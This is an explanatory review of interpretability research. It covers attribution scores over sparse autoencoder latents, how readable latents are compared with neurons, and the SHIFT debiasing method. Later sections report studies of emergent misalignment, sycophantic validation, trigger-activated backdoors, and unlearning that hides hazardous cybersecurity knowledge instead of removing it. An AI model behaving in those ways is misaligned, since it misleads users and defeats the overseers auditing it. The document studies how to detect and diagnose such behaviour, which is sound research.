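A list of scored latents doesn't show which latents act through which others. To find out, Marks and colleagues score connections, called edges, with the same linear approximation. If $u$ is a latent in an earlier layer and $d$ one in a later layer, the edge between them scores

$$s_{u \to d} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u^0)$$

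The middle factor is how much the later latent responds to the earlier one. Some of that response may pass through other units already in the circuit, so Marks and colleagues subtract the indirect part when they connect the residual streams of neighbouring layers. Arora and colleagues, who connect neurons, get the direct effect by stopping the gradient at the MLPs in between.

An edge between two latents depends on the later latent's encoder, which the scores of single latents could ignore. If that encoder uses a ReLU, the later latent's derivative is zero whenever it is off. An earlier latent that keeps a later one off therefore has no edge to it, even though ablating the earlier one might turn the later one on. For SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest latents, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) gives a condition under which a linear approximation correctly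 predicts whether a latent is kept: the latent's distance from the cutoff must exceed a bound on the prediction's error.

### Leaving out the encoder

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, use a simpler formula. They drop the encoder and measure how far the activation extends along each decoder direction. If $m$ is the log-probability of a completion and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation over many prompts, their score is

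$$s_i^{\mathrm{proj}} = \big((\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}) \cdot \mathbf{v}_i\big)\,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

with decoder directions of length 1. The projection $(\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}) \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$ takes the place of $f_i - f_i^0$. It is still a first-order estimate of an intervention, but the intervention is different. It resets everything that the activation contains along $\mathbf{v}_i$, whereas ablating a latent removes only what the SAE ascribed to that latent.

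In the worked example, with $\bar{\mathbf{x}} = 0$, the projections on the three directions are 3, 2 and 3.4. The scores change from 2, 0 and 1.2 to 6, −2 and 1.36. Latent 2 now counts as the strongest push towards "is", although the encoder gave it an activation of zero. The activation vector extends 2 units along latent 2's direction, but the SAE had already accounted for that through latent 3 and the error.

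The scores now add up to 5.36 instead of 4 because the decoder directions overlap, so part of the activation is counted more than once. The sum is correct for every activation and gradient only if the directions are mutually perpendicular and span the space, which is impossible when an SAE has more latents than the space has dimensions. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with 2 million latents. If that many directions were spread evenly over a 4,000-dimensional space, the scores would add up to about 500 times the correct total.

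None of this matters much for their purpose, which is to find directions that change a model's behaviour when added to or subtracted from its activations. Steering this way works the same whether or not the encoder would have fired. In their case studies of misaligned answers, they ranked latents by the difference in score between a good and a bad completion of the same prompt, then tested each of the top 100 by steering. The activations at the prompt's tokens are identical for both completions, so the difference comes entirely from the gradients. Leaving out the encoder even helps here, because the projection uses the full activation. A concept that the encoder narrowly failed to detect still counts, and there is no reconstruction error to set aside.

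This matters when someone reads the scores as shares of an output, or uses them to build a circuit and test it by ablating latents. In the example, setting latent 2 to zero would change nothing because it is already zero, but its projection score predicts that the measure would rise by 2. Labels can also mislead, because people usually name a latent after the texts on which its encoder activates it most strongly. If the latent gets a high projection score on a text where the encoder doesn't activate it, its name may have nothing to do with that text.

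## How much easier latents are to read than neurons

A list of high-scoring latents is useful only if a reader can tell what each latent stands for. Researchers measure this by asking people to rate how readable each latent or neuron is from the texts on which it fires, or by having a language model describe it and then testing the description. In 2023 and 2024, latents scored well above neurons on both measures. In studies from late 2026, most neurons in current models were readable too. But these studies used different tests and models, so they do not simply overturn the earlier results.

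### How readability is measured

For each unit, Marks and colleagues showed human raters the tokens on which it activated most strongly, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated, and several passages with its activations shaded. The raters described the unit and then scored its interpretability from 0 to 100.

Looking only at the strongest activations can make a unit seem easier to interpret than it is. Suppose a neuron reaches an activation of 10 on mentions of Paris and 3 on legal contracts. Its top examples are all about Paris, so a rater will call it a Paris neuron. That label is wrong if the neuron later appears in an attribution for a sentence from a contract. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in this way, so they drew examples evenly from 11 equal intervals between zero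 and each unit's maximum activation.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) presents evidence that neurons like this imaginary one are common. In several language models, even the neurons most closely tied to one concept also responded to others. Each concept tended to have its own range of activation strengths, with little overlap between ranges. A rater who sees only the strongest activations would miss most of these concepts.

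Automated scoring uses language models instead of raters, so it can cover thousands of units. A model reads passages marked with a unit's activations and writes a short description of the unit. A model that sees only this description then predicts the unit's activation on each token of new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Bricken and colleagues took this method from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI but changed the test passages. The OpenAI version mixed a unit's top examples with random text. Most units are inactive on most random text, so this mainly tests whether a description separates strong activations from zero. Bricken and colleagues tested each unit on 60 nine-token passages, half of them drawn from across the unit's activation range.

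Even that may not expose a bad description. Suppose the imaginary neuron is at 10 on two passages about Paris and at 0 on two random passages. The description "mentions of Paris" leads to predictions of 10, 10, 0 and 0, which is a perfect correlation. The description misses the neuron's other concept, contracts, so if the test also includes two contracts, the prediction for each is 0 while the neuron is at 3. The rank correlation, which Bricken and colleagues used, still falls only to 0.87.

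A correlation with activations also doesn't measure how the unit affects the model's output. To test this, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, a unit's description and asked whether the unit makes a given token more likely. Half of the tokens came from those the unit promotes most and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The descriptions were based on texts that activate the unit, so Claude can do well only if the unit's effects match its inputs.

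### The comparisons of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues studied a single-layer transformer whose MLP block had 512 neurons. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on 8 billion samples of those neurons' activations. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, then scored 412 activation intervals from 162 units without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. The rubric covered confidence in the explanation, how well it fitted the activations and the effects on the output, and how specific it was.

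The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning Jermyn could form no hypothesis about it, while the median interval of a latent scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective. Claude also predicted the activations of latents significantly better than those of neurons. On the output test, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons. The labels of latents were therefore often wrong about effects too.

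Weak activations were a problem for latents as well as neurons. High-activation intervals fitted a latent's overall interpretation better than low-activation ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may be at a slight angle to the ideal one, and that some polysemanticity may go unnoticed at low activations.

Superposition was not the only reason they expected neurons to be hard to read. They had also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A small example explains why. Suppose four situations are equally common, each with its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is

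$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires in two of the situations, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, so the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. An SAE minimises squared error instead, which need not favour polysemanticity, so its latents could be cleaner than the neurons even in a layer without superposition.

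A latent can be easy to read without reflecting anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and were easy to label even though the shuffled model had no learned structure. Bricken and colleagues could not make much sense of the other latents. Some of the readability of latents therefore comes from regularities in the text, so a fair comparison with neurons should give little credit for single-token latents.

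In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion on small Pythia models. Under automated scoring, SAE latents were more interpretable than the directions other methods found. Much of their comparison was on the residual stream, where the built-in alternative to a latent is a coordinate, not a neuron.

The human ratings in Marks et al. (2024) have the same limitation, since their "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream and of attention and MLP outputs. Raters scored randomly drawn units and the 30 units with the largest attribution scores on each of two tasks, subject-verb agreement and telling professors from nurses by their biographies. The average ratings were as follows.

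| Units | Random | Top 30 for agreement | Top 30 for biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| SAE latents | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

Latents with high attribution scores were more readable than random latents, which matters because readers of an attribution see the high-scoring ones. Coordinates with high scores were about as unreadable as random coordinates. The gap in readability between latents and coordinates was 20 points for random units and 45 points for the biographies.

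The raters were machine learning researchers Marks and colleagues recruited from the Slack channel of ARENA, an AI safety training programme. They often described a unit by topic and overlooked grammar, for example writing "text about politics" for a unit that fires on plural nouns. This may partly explain why latents for agreement, a grammatical task, got lower ratings than latents for biographies.

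Coordinates were also harder to describe. A latent's activation is never negative, but a coordinate can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so a description has to explain both signs. Marks and colleagues show one coordinate that is positive on tokens that start with a capital letter and negative on many other tokens with no visible theme.

Arora and colleagues object that earlier comparisons used MLP outputs as the neuron baseline instead of activations inside the MLP block. The objection applies to Marks and colleagues but not to Bricken and colleagues, who rated actual neurons. The best early evidence that latents are easier to read than neurons therefore comes from a one-layer model with 512 neurons.

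### How many jobs a neuron has

In the October 2026 essay that disputes superposition, Cammarata treats each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate unit, called a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started, which introduced automated scoring, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

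Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes the comparison with latents fairer, because latents have only one sign. But a neuron that fires positively on cooking and negatively on tax law counts as two interpretable poles even though it responds to two unrelated concepts. The estimate of 90% is therefore compatible with many neurons being polysemantic in the usual sense.

The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that most remaining polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's existing uses lead to related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who knows this history would count these uses as one job, but someone who sees only the activating texts may see two or three unrelated triggers. A strict rubric that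 rewards specific descriptions would give the neuron a low score.

Neurons have more related uses when weak activations are counted. For example, Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. The neuron also had a use that seemed unrelated but turned out to be predicting "boat" as the next word. The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata writes that the exact share depends on the cutoff for weak activations, and offers it as a broad indication in an informal essay. In smaller samples that Cammarata checked more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

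Africa (2026) summarises the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* and reports that Cammarata found SAEs mostly learned copies of existing neurons. If this is right, SAEs may add little, because such latents would be about as readable as the neurons they copy. Bricken and colleagues, however, had found several latents in their one-layer model that did not correspond to any neuron. Both findings can hold, since the two models differ in size by a factor of many thousands.

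Tigges and colleagues count a neuron's jobs by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouping cases with similar connections into "modes". Two texts on different topics can belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had only one mode or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

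Tigges and colleagues chose modes because modes depend less on a rater's sense of which topics belong together. They treat the similarity of the activating texts as secondary, but human raters mainly judge that similarity, so a neuron can have a single mode and still get a low rating. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### How much the weak activations matter

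If the unreadable part of a neuron's behaviour lies in its weak activations, how much this matters depends on whether the model needs them. Tigges and colleagues tested this by ablation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each layer of an MoE model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

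An increase of this size would raise a model's loss from 2.0 to about 2.06, which is equivalent to giving the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. Tigges and colleagues call the effects on capabilities modest. They find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which are also the activations that their descriptions predict best.

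If this holds generally, it weakens the case for sampling evenly across a neuron's range. A rater who draws examples from 11 equal intervals weights each interval equally, even if the lowest ones contribute little to the model's behaviour. An attribution already weights activations by their size, though many small contributions can still add up.

The share of activations that can be removed also depends on which neurons are counted. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but left the shared expert, which is active on every token, intact. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If all these neurons are ranked together, 12% of them must be kept to stay within the same increase in loss.

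inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and recorded how many neurons each had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they run every neuron on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

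The number of neurons needed still rose, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, because larger models have so many more neurons. The increase in the other dense families ranged from 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite to roughly sixfold in Qwen3. A full account of one token would therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it were readable. An attribution for a narrow contrast, such as "are" against "is", needs far fewer units because most of what the model computes about a token is the same in both cases.

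These shares matter more for readability than the totals. On average, only 6% of a neuron's activations lie above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token, so at least two thirds of the activations it needs must lie between those percentiles. Descriptions that work only for the strongest activations would leave most of the needed ones unexplained. This estimate combines measurements from different models, and descriptions may work for weaker activations in Gemma 3. But it suggests that weak activations are harder to dismiss in dense models than in the model Tigges and colleagues studied.

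The router may also make neurons in MoE models look cleaner. inneratom-ai found that the strongest activations of such neurons fell on few distinct tokens, but only when it limited the measurement to tokens that the router sent to their expert. In two MoE models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting rather than from the neurons. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose routing depends much less on the token's identity, and does not assume that the result carries over.

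The router in an MoE model makes attributions to neurons easier to read. A neuron in an expert processes only the tokens routed to that expert, so its label only has to fit those tokens. Results from MoE models may therefore overstate how readable neurons are in a dense model, where each neuron processes every token.

### Whether a description predicts anything

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description and a passage, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the passage made the neuron fire or was random text. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

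Random text makes the detection test easy. The description "places in the United States" is much too broad for a neuron that fires on Colorado, but it would still separate most of the neuron's passages from random ones. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah.

High accuracy on a balanced test is also weak evidence of how well a description would do on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 1 passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on passages of either kind. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so only about 1 in 50 flagged passages would make the neuron fire strongly. The description can still be useful for attribution, where the reader already knows that the neuron fired and wants to know why, but the 95% accuracy doesn't measure how much of the neuron's behaviour the description explains.

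The simulation test is more demanding because, unlike a correlation, it weights each error by how much the error affects the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues first ablated a neuron, which damages those predictions. They then used the neuron's description to predict its activation on each token and replaced the ablated activations with the predicted values. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, which is a smaller share of the total damage unless all of it could be undone.

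All these results depend on the texts that researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, the company where Tigges, Cammarata and their colleagues work, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the findings are based on. Interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so the most important test of a description is whether it also fits unfamiliar text. testingthewaters proposes testing explanations on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt. A minimum standard would be that an explanation helps us predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

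testingthewaters reports no experiments, but there is earlier evidence for the concern. Among the reasons why researchers gave up on neurons, Shone and Dunlap list a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that a neuron's explanation can change with the dataset. A neuron that looks like a detector for song titles in one collection of texts may look like a detector for dates in another, simply because each collection contains only some of what activates it.

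Latents have this problem too, and in one respect it is worse. The dataset used for labelling affects only a neuron's description, because the neuron itself is fixed after the model is trained. For a latent, the SAE's training data also determines its direction. If that data contains no jailbreaks, the SAE may have no latent for them, and their effect on the activation will end up in the reconstruction error or in latents with unsuitable labels.

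### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

A unit that fires on unrelated texts may still do the same thing each time. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the activating texts would see password cracking and the Bible, and would probably call the neuron polysemantic. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not include "John".

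This is possible because a neuron's output vector is fixed. The neuron's contribution always lies along the same line, however complicated the conditions under which it fires, and the sign of the activation determines its direction. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested these readings by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers.

Their finding that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases does not conflict with the poor ratings neurons received in 2023. A neuron may fire on ten unrelated kinds of text and contribute the same single concept each time. It would get a poor rating from someone judging it by its inputs, but it would not count towards the 1%.

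A neuron's output is easiest to read near the end of a model, where its vector directly changes the scores of particular tokens. In earlier layers, the vector first passes through other neurons and attention heads, which could use it in different ways. Shone and Dunlap found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes reading neurons by their outputs more plausible outside the final layers.

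They also looked at facts, which seem to be spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So each neuron in a long list may still be readable, even though no single neuron contains the fact.

To understand an attribution, we need to know both what makes a unit fire, which explains why its activation is large on this input, and what it adds, which explains why that activation helps or hurts the answer. For example, if the John neuron scores highly on a question about the Gospels, the label "password cracking" would make the attribution look like a mistake, whereas "adds John" would explain the score.

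The same is true of latents, whose labels also come mostly from the texts that activate them. In the output test by Bricken and colleagues, such labels predicted effects better for latents than for neurons. Neurons may have done poorly because their effects were unreadable, or because the descriptions of their inputs were too poor to predict effects that were clear. The John neuron shows that the second explanation is possible. To find out which is right, researchers would have to describe both neurons and latents directly from their outputs and rate those descriptions.

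Neurons can be useful in practice when they are read both by what makes them fire and by what they contribute. In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in both ways to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' labels were probably not mostly wrong, since they picked out useful detectors.

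### The advantage that remains

The older and newer studies mostly answer different questions, so they would judge the John neuron differently and all be correct. It would lose points on Bricken and colleagues' rubric because no specific description of its inputs covers both password cracking and the Gospels. The description "password cracking or the author of a Gospel" might do very well in Tigges and colleagues' detection test, since random text rarely mentions either. Shone and Dunlap would count the neuron as adding one concept.

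Latents have a clear advantage over neurons when the aim is one specific description of the texts that activate a unit. The direct evidence comes from a tiny model, where the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. If Cammarata's estimate is even roughly right, the median neuron pole in a current model would score well above 0, so the gap would be smaller there. How much smaller is unknown, because the headline results of 2026 don't include latents scored by the same method as the neurons. There is currently little evidence that latents are better than neurons when the aim is to describe what a unit adds to the output.

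The most useful missing experiment would repeat the design of Bricken and colleagues on a large dense model. Raters would judge latents and neuron poles from the same layer, on the same texts and across the full range of activations, without knowing which were which. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the claim that 90% of poles have one main function, but that study alone would not show whether latents are easier to read than neurons.

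Such an experiment should also include units chosen by attribution. Marks and colleagues found that high-scoring latents were up to 29 points more readable than random ones, but these studies include no comparable ratings for neurons inside the MLP block. Even if random neurons are harder to read than random latents, the few neurons that matter for a given answer could be as clear as the latents that matter for it.

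Comparing equal numbers of latents and neurons would still give latents an advantage, because narrower units are easier to describe. Bricken and colleagues used eight latents for every neuron, and larger SAEs often split a broad concept among several narrower latents, so covering the same behaviour may take more of them. A fairer comparison would score the whole set of descriptions a reader needs for one answer, by how well the set predicts the model's behaviour and how long it takes to read.

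## What attribution over latents has been used for

Readable scores are worth having if they let people do something they could not do with neurons. Two applications come closest to testing whether they do. Marks and colleagues used latents to remove a gender bias from a classifier, after failing to do so with coordinates of the model's activations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used latents to look for the causes of misaligned answers, but did not report a comparison with neurons.

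### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

A classifier can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. If every nurse in its training data is a woman and every professor is a man, it can score perfectly by detecting gender. The usual remedies need labelled examples that break the pattern, such as biographies of male nurses. Marks and colleagues designed a method for cases where no such examples are available and called it SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

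1. Score latents by their effect on the classifier's loss on its training data, and keep those above a threshold.
2. Have a person inspect each remaining latent and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant latents.
4. Optionally, train the edited classifier a little more on the same data.

The person judging the latents needs to know the task but not what the classifier has wrongly learned. For example, someone who sees a latent for feminine pronouns can reject it as irrelevant to professions even if they never suspected a gender bias.

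Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies labelled by profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Each SAE had 64 latents for every coordinate of its input activation, far too many to inspect. Attribution with a zero baseline narrowed them to 67. Marks and colleagues inspected these in an interface like the one they used for their readability ratings and judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

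| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 coordinates ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
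| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female and "professor" as male. An unbiased classifier would score about 50%. The last column is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. Concept bottleneck probing is an alternative method that classifies a biography only by how similar its representation is to a set of concept vectors.

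Almost all of the original classifier's errors are on female professors and male nurses, which the averages don't show. For male professors and female nurses, a correct answer about profession also matches gender, and for the other two groups it never does. If $p$ is profession accuracy and $g$ is gender accuracy, the classifier is therefore right about the profession of a share $p + g - 0.5$ of male professors and female nurses, and $p - g + 0.5$ of female professors and male nurses. For the original classifier, these shares are 99.3% and 24.5%. SHIFT lowers the first to 92.5% and raises the second to 84.5%.

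Further training on the same biased data raised accuracy again without bringing the bias back. The edited classifier then did about as well overall as one trained on balanced data.

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with coordinates, but they could interpret essentially none of them and gave up on that version. Instead, they picked the 55 coordinates with the largest effect on gender accuracy, using gender labels from the balanced set that were not available to SHIFT. Even with this help, after the coordinates were ablated, the classifier was right on only 52.3% of the people who broke the pattern, which is close to guessing.

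The comparison is good evidence that latents were more useful than coordinates in Pythia-70M, but it didn't test neurons. It also allowed 55 units of each kind, which may have been too few coordinates. In the subject-verb experiments, ablating a few latents destroyed the model's performance, while it took hundreds of coordinates to do the same.

When Marks and colleagues chose the 55 latents using gender labels instead of human judgement, profession accuracy was the same as with SHIFT and accuracy on the worst group was lower. But the people judging the latents had designed the experiment, so they knew that gender was the unwanted cue. A stricter test would give the 67 latents to people who knew only that the classifier was meant to identify professions. Gender is also easy to recognise, unlike a cue such as the formatting used by one source of documents.

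Later work suggests that having interpretable latents matters more than how the list of latents is compiled. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the experiment with a different selection method, CircuitLasso, and reports accuracies similar to SHIFT's or slightly better. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, replaces the human judge with a probe, a small classifier that predicts gender from the model's activations. The benchmark ablates the latents that contribute most to the probe and checks whether profession accuracy improves. This tests whether an SAE has separate latents for gender and profession, but it requires gender labels, which SHIFT was designed not to need.

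### Finding latents behind misaligned answers

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its causes by comparing GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning. They ranked the 2.1 million latents of an SAE by how much their average activation had risen and kept 1,000 candidates. They then steered the model with each candidate's decoder direction, which narrowed the list to 10 latents.

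The "toxic persona" latent controlled misalignment most strongly but ranked only tenth by increase in activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the latents whose activations change most do not necessarily cause the behaviour, so a shortlist based on these changes can miss the ones that do. The approach also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

Their alternative needs one model that misbehaves some of the time. They sample answers to the same prompt until they have one with the behaviour, $C$, and one without it, $C'$. Using the same projection onto decoder directions as before, the difference in attribution is

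$$\Delta_i = \big((\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}) \cdot \mathbf{v}_i\big)\,\big((\mathbf{g}_C - \mathbf{g}_{C'}) \cdot \mathbf{v}_i\big)$$

where $\mathbf{g}_C$ is the gradient of the log-probability of $C$. They average this over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs. Subtracting one gradient from the other removes whatever makes both answers likely, such as staying on topic.

Suppose a model has learned to give bad health advice, and we compare three imaginary latents. The table shows projections relative to their averages.

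| Latent | Projection in misaligned model | Projection in aligned model | Difference in gradient | Attribution difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical vocabulary | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Film villains | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Contempt | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Selecting by activation difference picks the latent for medical vocabulary, which became more active during fine-tuning but hardly affects the model's answer. Selecting by gradient picks the latent for film villains, which would push strongly towards the bad answer if it were more active. Attribution picks the latent for contempt, because it is both unusually active and able to affect the answer.

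Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend applying the method to answers the model itself produced, rather than answers written by a person or another model. The aim is to explain what the model did, and it might never have produced those other answers.

The score estimates how much a latent's presence in the prompt raised the odds of the bad answer. It can't be used to explain why the model gave one answer rather than the other on a particular occasion, because both answers came from the same prompt and the same activations, and random sampling decided between them. Latents that become active only after the answer has begun receive no score.

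### The two case studies

In one case study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing examined a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. Of the SAE's roughly 2 million latents, they kept the 100 with the largest attribution difference between the paired answers. Many of these had decoder directions close to the output vectors of words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

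To check the shortlist, they steered the misaligned model away from each latent and a separate, well-behaved model towards it, then had GPT-5 grade the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two models. The attribution shortlist contained more latents that could change behaviour in either direction, and its average effect was larger.

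In the other case study, a model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The study used 148 pairs of answers, and attribution again produced the better shortlist.

The same latent came first in both rankings. Of the latents tested, it also steered a model most strongly towards either behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The texts that activated it most were political arguments, which GPT-5 described as "emotionally charged public commentary". Steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary answers, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

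Attribution is most useful when it suggests a cause that nobody thought to look for. For example, it suggested that a latent for heated political writing plays a role in validating a user's beliefs.

The steering results show that the latent can cause these behaviours, but not how much it contributed to the original answers. A latent might add 0.05 to the log-probability of a bad answer at its normal strength, yet produce outrageous answers when researchers add its direction at many times that strength. Steering a well-behaved model towards a latent also tests a different model from the one that gave the original answers.

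The attribution score estimates how much the log-probabilities of the two original answers would change if the latent's projection were reset to its average on the original prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report measuring this change directly, so their results support the shortlist but not the sizes of the scores.

Steering is also an odd way to compare selection methods here. The paper itself says that gradients are better than attribution for finding latents that steer well, but it compares attribution only with activation difference. A shortlist chosen by gradient might have done better on the same test while being worse at identifying what caused the original answers.

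### Neurons in similar roles

The case studies have no neuron baseline, so they don't show whether the SAE was necessary. The formula would also work with neurons. One could multiply each neuron's deviation from its average activation by the difference in gradient, then steer with the neuron's output vector. A short exploratory post, *do we need sparsity afterall*, tries something similar on Gemma-2-2B. Comparisons between prompts were often interpretable when limited to the neurons with the most causal leverage. For example, some neurons appeared to track entities. The work took about 20 hours, and the post leaves open whether the result holds more generally.

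Shone and Dunlap give stronger evidence that neurons can be used for some of these tasks. The neurons they chose detected harmful text, and they also steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons based on their most activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. They then used each neuron's output vector as a steering vector, without an SAE or labelled examples. This method is more plausible if neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, as their companion post found.

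*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering, so matching SAEs at it would be a modest achievement. Steering is therefore better seen as a way to check what a latent does than as a reason to train an SAE.

Choosing neurons by description requires the searcher to already know what to look for, a limitation that attribution avoids. Someone trying to stop undesirable validation would look for neurons about flattery or agreement, and would probably pass over one about political commentary.

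Shone and Dunlap look for unexpected causes in fine-tuned models another way, by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the model before fine-tuning. They applied this to backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), emergent misalignment, and subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it instead. However, these comparisons need the original model, one of the requirements that Dupre la Tour and Mossing wanted to avoid.

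None of this work repeats SHIFT with neurons from inside the MLP blocks. The obstacle in 2024 was that people could not interpret the units. The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues suggest that this may be a much smaller problem for neurons in a large current model, but interpretable neurons might still not be enough. If a neuron responds to both women's names and hospital wards, keeping it preserves the gender cue and ablating it removes useful evidence about nurses, even if a person can describe the neuron perfectly well.

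### When a shortlist is enough

In both applications, researchers use scores over latents to choose candidates to check by hand or by experiment. The useful latents only need to rank near the top, so the scale of the scores and the order within the shortlist don't matter. A false positive adds one more inspection or steering run, which is much less work than testing 2 million latents.

Missing a latent can be more serious, especially in SHIFT. If a gender latent scores too low to be listed, nobody inspects it and it stays in the classifier. Balanced test data would reveal the remaining bias, but SHIFT is meant for cases without such data.

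Some questions do require accurate scores. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need at Anthropic for forensic investigation and root-cause analysis of misaligned behaviour. Suppose such an investigation gives the "provocative" latent a score of 0.6 and a latent for wanting to please the user a score of 0.5. Both would make a shortlist even with poor estimates. But if the first estimate is 30% too high, the true order is reversed, and a report naming provocation as the main cause would be wrong.

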